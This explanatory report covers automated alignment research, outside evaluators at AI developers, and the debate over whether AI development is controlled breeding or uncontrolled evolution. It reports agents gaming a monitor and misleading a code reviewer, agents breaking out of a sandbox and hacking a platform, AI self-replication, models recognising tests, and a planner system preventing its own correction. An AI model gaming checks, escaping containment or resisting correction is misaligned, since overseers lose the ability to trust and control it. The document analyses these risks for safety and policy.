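The monitoring system found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated a test, or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their code. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault. Opus 4.8 did both the research and the final review of suspicious cases, so the monitoring may have missed kinds of cheating that Opus 4.8 doesn't recognise.

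Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some but not most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

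That result is impressive for so little data, but Petri was no longer an independent test, because it supplied the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise. The study also didn't examine whether the improvements would persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model may go through before release.

All of this depends on a test that can detect the fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses research tasks that lack a clear standard and are hard to supervise. Automated work on these tasks may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers may then be confident in a model they have failed to align.

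Chen and colleagues agree that their agents need a benchmark to improve against. They suggest developing a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test. AI would then extend the selection to new faults, but people would need to check that the test measures the fault that worried them.

### Rejecting a model

OpenAI's staff have used their power to stop a training run. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it imposed further restrictions on a model called Astra because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities.

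In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. The restrictions shifted computing power from one lineage of models to others but hardly reduced the total amount of training.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. People still did the selecting at this step, since they rejected a variant that was close to release. The effect on later models depends on what OpenAI does with the base model, the version before the final stages of training. If the next release starts from the same base, it may inherit any fault already there. The shelved model can also still write code and data for its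 successors if staff keep using it internally.

A developer can still use a version that users never see to build later ones, as in the experiments with permission checks. To remove a fault from this line of models, the developer has to find out which stage of training it came from.

### How far outside the evaluators are

Company staff are outside evaluators in the sense that the model doesn't determine their decision. They are less independent when they base that decision on the model's own code reviews, success ratings and analyses. Their employer also earns money by releasing models, so they may want different things from a model than the public does.

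METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to staff interviews and to data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

METR estimates that in October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, a figure it also considers very uncertain.

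This can be reconciled with Anthropic's own Risk Report of August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that the company did not yet believe AI had made its research twice as fast. METR compared the present with an earlier period, whereas Anthropic compared research with and without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for four fifths of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, and AI would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This calculation is rough, since Anthropic's researchers already used some AI in the earlier period.

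An outside reviewer can also challenge weak evidence from inside the company. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, raises a similar objection to survey answers. It also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

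However, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

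Anthropic has also said that it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations. They are to have access to its processes, systems and data comparable to that of employees (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Evaluators with permanent access could follow a model through training instead of reviewing it afterwards. But they select only if a bad finding can stop a training run or a release, or if someone with the power to stop one acts on the finding.

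The arrangements with METR and the embedded evaluators began with the developer's consent. A law could instead require audits and specify who conducts them, what the auditors may see and what they must publish. OpenAI argues that the law should require developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, whereas the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. A duty to publish would give outsiders better information, but an auditor could select only if the law also let the auditor, or a regulator who receives the findings, block a model.

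### When the tests stop separating models

An evaluator with full access and a veto still needs tests that can tell models apart. METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. If the next two models both complete nearly every task, the test can't show which is more capable. In June 2026, METR described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test is a less reliable guide to their behaviour in use.

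On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reports that METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio.

The uncertainty affects how often an outside evaluator needs to test. Suppose a thorough safety assessment takes three months. If the developer's models improve at 1.3 times the earlier pace, the assessment period brings about four months' worth of progress at the old pace. At 3 times, it brings nine months' worth, and the assessment may describe a model the developer has already replaced.

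## The dispute over controlled breeding and uncontrolled evolution

A developer can withhold its own model but can't stop competitors from releasing theirs. Some researchers argue that this competition is becoming a form of natural selection, which will shape AI systems in ways no developer chose. Others reply that people are breeding AI systems, much as they breed dogs. Both sides believe that AI systems copying themselves outside human control would be dangerous. They disagree about how close that is and how much being the breeders protects people.

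### Competition and selfish traits

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the case for natural selection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, reduced the argument to three steps:

1. Evolution by natural selection produces selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
3. Future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

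The traits he has in mind are self-preservation, deception and the pursuit of power, which help a system's information spread. For the second step he relies on Lewontin's conditions. He argues that there will be many AI systems, that some will be fitter than others, and that some of their features will persist and spread more than others.

Hendrycks also does not expect such systems to cooperate with people, for a reason that Boudry and Friederich summarise. In nature, altruism evolves mostly among relatives or between partners who can return a favour, and he thinks neither condition is likely to hold for systems that surpass people at everything.

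*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* contrasts the risk from selection among many competing AI systems with earlier accounts of AI risk. Those accounts often relied on a training flaw that happened to produce a hostile system, usually a single one inside a leading laboratory. The risk from selection would not require such an accident.

### Dogs, cats and the control of reproduction

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. They expect selfishness only when selection is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses what survives. In their view, Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's broad definition of selection but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

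Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it regains that control. House cats are only partly domesticated in this sense, since most choose their own mates. A domesticated population need not be docile. If an army keeps the AI systems that are best at hitting targets, those systems are domesticated and also lethal. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe", and their argument addresses only the danger of uncontrolled evolution.

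They add that AI evolution is less Darwinian than biological evolution because developers borrow ideas across lineages and make large, planned changes. Planning matters more to the dispute than borrowing does, because borrowing makes the family tree harder to draw but doesn't stop selection. The Price equation allows a descendant to have several ancestors.

### Foresight without a human selector

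The same argument applies to AI systems that improve themselves. Boudry and Friederich think that a system outside human control might still plan its own evolution, deciding which features to develop, keep or remove. They see no reason to expect this process to be blinder than selection by people.

That is plausible, but it doesn't keep people in charge. Suppose an AI system runs an electricity grid, has the goal of cutting costs, and designs its own successors. It correctly predicts that a successor that keeps less reserve capacity would run the grid more cheaply, and replaces itself with that one. The successor does the same. The grid fails in the first hard winter. The selection wasn't blind and no selfish trait evolved, but people had stopped deciding which version ran, and the goal left out the reliability they wanted.

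The realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues analysed choose successors carefully and preserve their first utility function, including its mistakes. Foresight could even make the mistakes harder to correct, because a planner can anticipate a correction and prevent it, whereas under blind selection resistance appears only when a variant happens to have it.

Even if Boudry and Friederich are right that self-designing systems won't evolve selfishness, it doesn't follow that such systems will do what people want. Boudry and Friederich don't claim it does, and they set aside catastrophes that involve no gradual build-up of selfishness because these wouldn't be Darwinian.

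### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed the question in a paper on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper's breeder and ecosystem scenarios correspond closely to domestication and ferality, respectively.

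One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Small programs copy themselves there and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody scores them, and those that copy themselves more successfully leave more descendants. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such systems produce parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races. A parasite in Tierra is a short program that has no copying code of its own and uses a neighbour's. No one asked for parasites, but they spread because they save memory. People still controlled the computer and could switch it off, which shows that a population can be contained without anyone choosing what survives in it.

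The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself. Boudry reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry present it as a technique that is "edging closer" to an ecosystem, because its open-ended search also improves the system's ability to program. Boudry considers it controlled breeding, because people set the benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring.

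Whether the process is controlled breeding or uncontrolled evolution depends on who controls the tests and the copying. People control both, and the agents can't change either, so Boudry is right about the present system.

His opponents have a better case about where development is heading. The agents write their own variants, and an agent stays in the archive only if it can still edit code, so selection acts partly on the ability to produce successors. Later systems reduced the human role further. Hyperagents can rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its own evaluators, although people still set the examples it uses to compare them. Such a system would become an ecosystem if its agents could set their own scores, start copies without authorisation, or prevent their operators from shutting them down.

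| | Who controls copying? | What decides which variants spread? | Who plans the changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeding | People | The breeders' wishes | People |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A program that people wrote | Scores on tests that people chose | AI agents |
| An AI system free to design its successors | The system | The system's own criteria | The system |
| Tierra | The programs themselves | Success at copying | No one |

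The argument about blind selection concerns Tierra, but people have also lost the decision when a system freely designs its successors.

### Selecting for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with dogs is falsely reassuring. Breeders selected for traits such as fur colour, milk taste or corn stalk size, which don't affect people's power over the animal or plant. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, and superior cognition is what lets people control animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about their paper, adds that harm doesn't require superior intelligence, since the rabies virus is extremely simple and still manipulates the mammals it infects.

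Boudry answers with the example of chess computers. People have selected them for greater ability for decades, and they now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. In his view, a desire for dominance has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

However, chess is a poor test of the claim because a chess program only outputs moves. Better moves give it no new way to affect the computer it runs on, so selecting for strength couldn't have made it harder to contain. A coding agent is different because finding flaws in software is part of its work, and the sandbox that confines it is also software.

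A reader commenting on one of Boudry's later essays mentioned that in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The incident supports Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's view of what AI agents are able to do, but it doesn't refute Boudry's point about motives, because an agent can break out while doing a task without any desire to dominate.

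### A trait that nobody priced

In October 2026, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested how selection for one trait affects another. They created populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task, and each began with 1,000 units of currency. A run had 25 rounds:

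1. Every agent solved the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers, and earned 100 units for any answer.
2. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, each token of output cost 1 unit and wrong answers cost nothing.
3. Agents with a balance below zero left the population.
4. To replace each of them, a model rewrote the prompt of an agent chosen at random from the five most profitable survivors.

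In a third, neutral condition, two random agents left each round, and rewritten copies of random agents took their places. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rules. The agents also had no memory and got no feedback, so they couldn't plan to exploit the market. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times:

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
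|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The token market did not select for accuracy directly, but accuracy collapsed. A model that writes out its working uses more tokens and makes fewer mistakes, so selection against tokens was also selection against correct answers. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. Some late prompts in this market contained the instruction "Silence is mandatory". Variety disappeared as well. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from the same founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

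The neutral condition gives an estimate of the transmission term in the Price equation. Accuracy rose in that condition, so rewriting alone may increase accuracy, although the rise could be due to chance. If rewriting also raised accuracy in the token market, selection lowered it by more.

This experiment is a breeder scenario because the researchers set the payment rules and controlled the copying. It produced agents that were cheap and nearly useless. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the result resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes, though no agent was pursuing its own interest. The experiment is deliberately simple, with one model, one kind of task and no customers who check the answers, and it does not test controllability directly. But it shows that selecting for one trait in language model agents can also change a correlated one, which is the mechanism that worries Müller,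 Steels and Szathmáry. How closely cognitive capacity and controllability are linked remains to be measured.

### Many breeders with different wishes

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then copy and modify it cheaply. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and an attacker may select for offensive capability. They think this resembles ecology more than animal husbandry.

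Boudry replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless separate, often unconscious decisions, without a central programme. He adds that because people want different things, AI systems should be less likely to all converge on one type, just as dogs have diverged into many breeds.

This works only for traits on which the breeders disagree. Suppose 1,000 companies each modify an open-weight model for a different purpose, but all prefer versions that cost less to run. The companies pull the population in many directions to suit their purposes, but they all pull it towards lower cost. If the cheaper versions also check their work less, checking declines across the population even though no company wanted that.

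Boudry also counts attackers as breeders, because they select for what they value. This is correct by his definition, but it means that a bred system can still be dangerous, since one that criminals have bred for hacking may fit their aims perfectly.

Open weights also let people keep a variant that no one has the power to eliminate. A developer who finds a fault can fix it in the next version but can't recall the copies that others have downloaded, and each owner can delete only their own. Owners still choose which variants to keep, so selection isn't blind, but an outside evaluator can no longer reject a variant for the whole population.

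### Containing systems that have gone feral

If AI systems did begin to reproduce in the wild, attempts to remove them might make them harder to remove. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this with antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria behind. The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are a million copies of a system and one in a thousand has a trait that helps it to hide. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those with the trait:

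| Clean-ups | Copies left | Share with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10,490 | 5% |
| 2 | 350 | 71% |
| 3 | 126 | 99% |

The clean-ups remove all but about one copy in 8,000. But if the survivors multiply again, nearly all their descendants will have the trait, and the same method will remove only half of them.

Boudry agrees that feral systems would probably be hard to eradicate, but expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He thinks well-behaved AI systems would help hunt down the feral ones. In his view, a rogue system could plausibly win permanently only if it improved itself too fast for anyone to respond.

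Past arms races against computer viruses are an uncertain guide to one against evolvable AI. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because they copy themselves without mutations or any other source of variation. An AI system that could rewrite its own code would have such a source. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could also inherit improvements that a system acquired during use, and could improve by design instead of waiting for useful random mutations. Defenders would have AI systems with the same advantages, so these differences don't settle who would win.

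Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend that humans keep absolute central control over the reproduction of AI systems, because they argue that any weaker control selects for escape. Taken literally, this would rule out open-weight models, which users copy without central approval.

### What outward tests can miss

Boudry condensed his objections into a PNAS commentary, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in July 2026 with *Reply to Boudry*. They maintain that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. As AI systems become more complex, they argue, evaluation will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers see what a system does but not what makes it do so. Such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures.

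Suppose a system fails catastrophically in one task out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding no failures. If people give the system a million tasks a day, they can expect ten failures a day. Testers would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and no number would be enough if the failure occurs only in conditions that the tests leave out.

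Boudry concedes most of this point in *What Does AI Want?* He answers that dog breeders also selected by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But unlike a rare fault in one dog, a fault in a popular model may be present in millions of running copies. Breeders also get to watch many dogs over their whole lives before relying on the breed.

Müller and colleagues see deception as a route from breeding to uncontrolled evolution. A system that can deceive people gains leverage over them, which may help it obtain the means to replicate. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive, because a deployed model has no stake in whether anyone believes it. In his earlier essay, he also argued that companies retrain models that seem to deceive, so the trait reduces a model's chances of having successors.

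Such retraining acts only on what someone detects. In Zhou's self-play experiment, training a model to win a judge's approval made its wrong answers more convincing, with no self-interest involved. If testers reject every model they catch misleading them, the remaining models may be honest or may mislead people in ways testers don't notice.

The reply argues that the threat is near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or authorisation. However, Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability.

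They also appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration and write that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear energy led to tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. His objection is stronger against their version than against the Rio text, which covers only cost-effective measures. Boudry nevertheless supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

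### Measuring whether a system can evolve

A ban needs a way to tell which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a PNAS letter of 10 July, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to enforce until someone translates it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines the whole system around a model for five properties:

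- **Replication:** the system can create copies or new instances of itself autonomously.
- **Heredity:** prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist.
- **Variation:** the system can change, for example by rewriting its instructions, fine-tuning or merging models.
- **Selection:** rewards, benchmarks, market performance, evasion of controls or other pressures favour some variants.
- **Access:** the system can use browsers, cloud computing, robots or an institution's procedures.

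They consider this urgent because of systems such as Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. A test before the run would examine a different system from the one that exists at the end.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, merged models and reward models. They could release a system only if it did not acquire cloud resources autonomously or deploy itself without supervision, ran in a sandbox with independent logs of risky actions, and passed shutdown tests that the developer had specified in advance. Each variant would also need a revocable signature.

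The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has heredity, variation and selection, even though people choose its tests. The five properties therefore identify systems that can evolve, including those under a breeder's control. The release conditions better distinguish breeding from ferality because they concern what a system can do without permission. Some of these conditions would be hard to apply to open-weight models. Revoking a signature doesn't delete a copy on someone's own computer, and the owner may be able to run it without the signature.

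Rana and Singh don't set numerical thresholds for the five properties. A regulator would still have to decide, for example, how long a change in an agent's memory must persist before it counts as heritable, and how many new instances a system may start without a person's approval.
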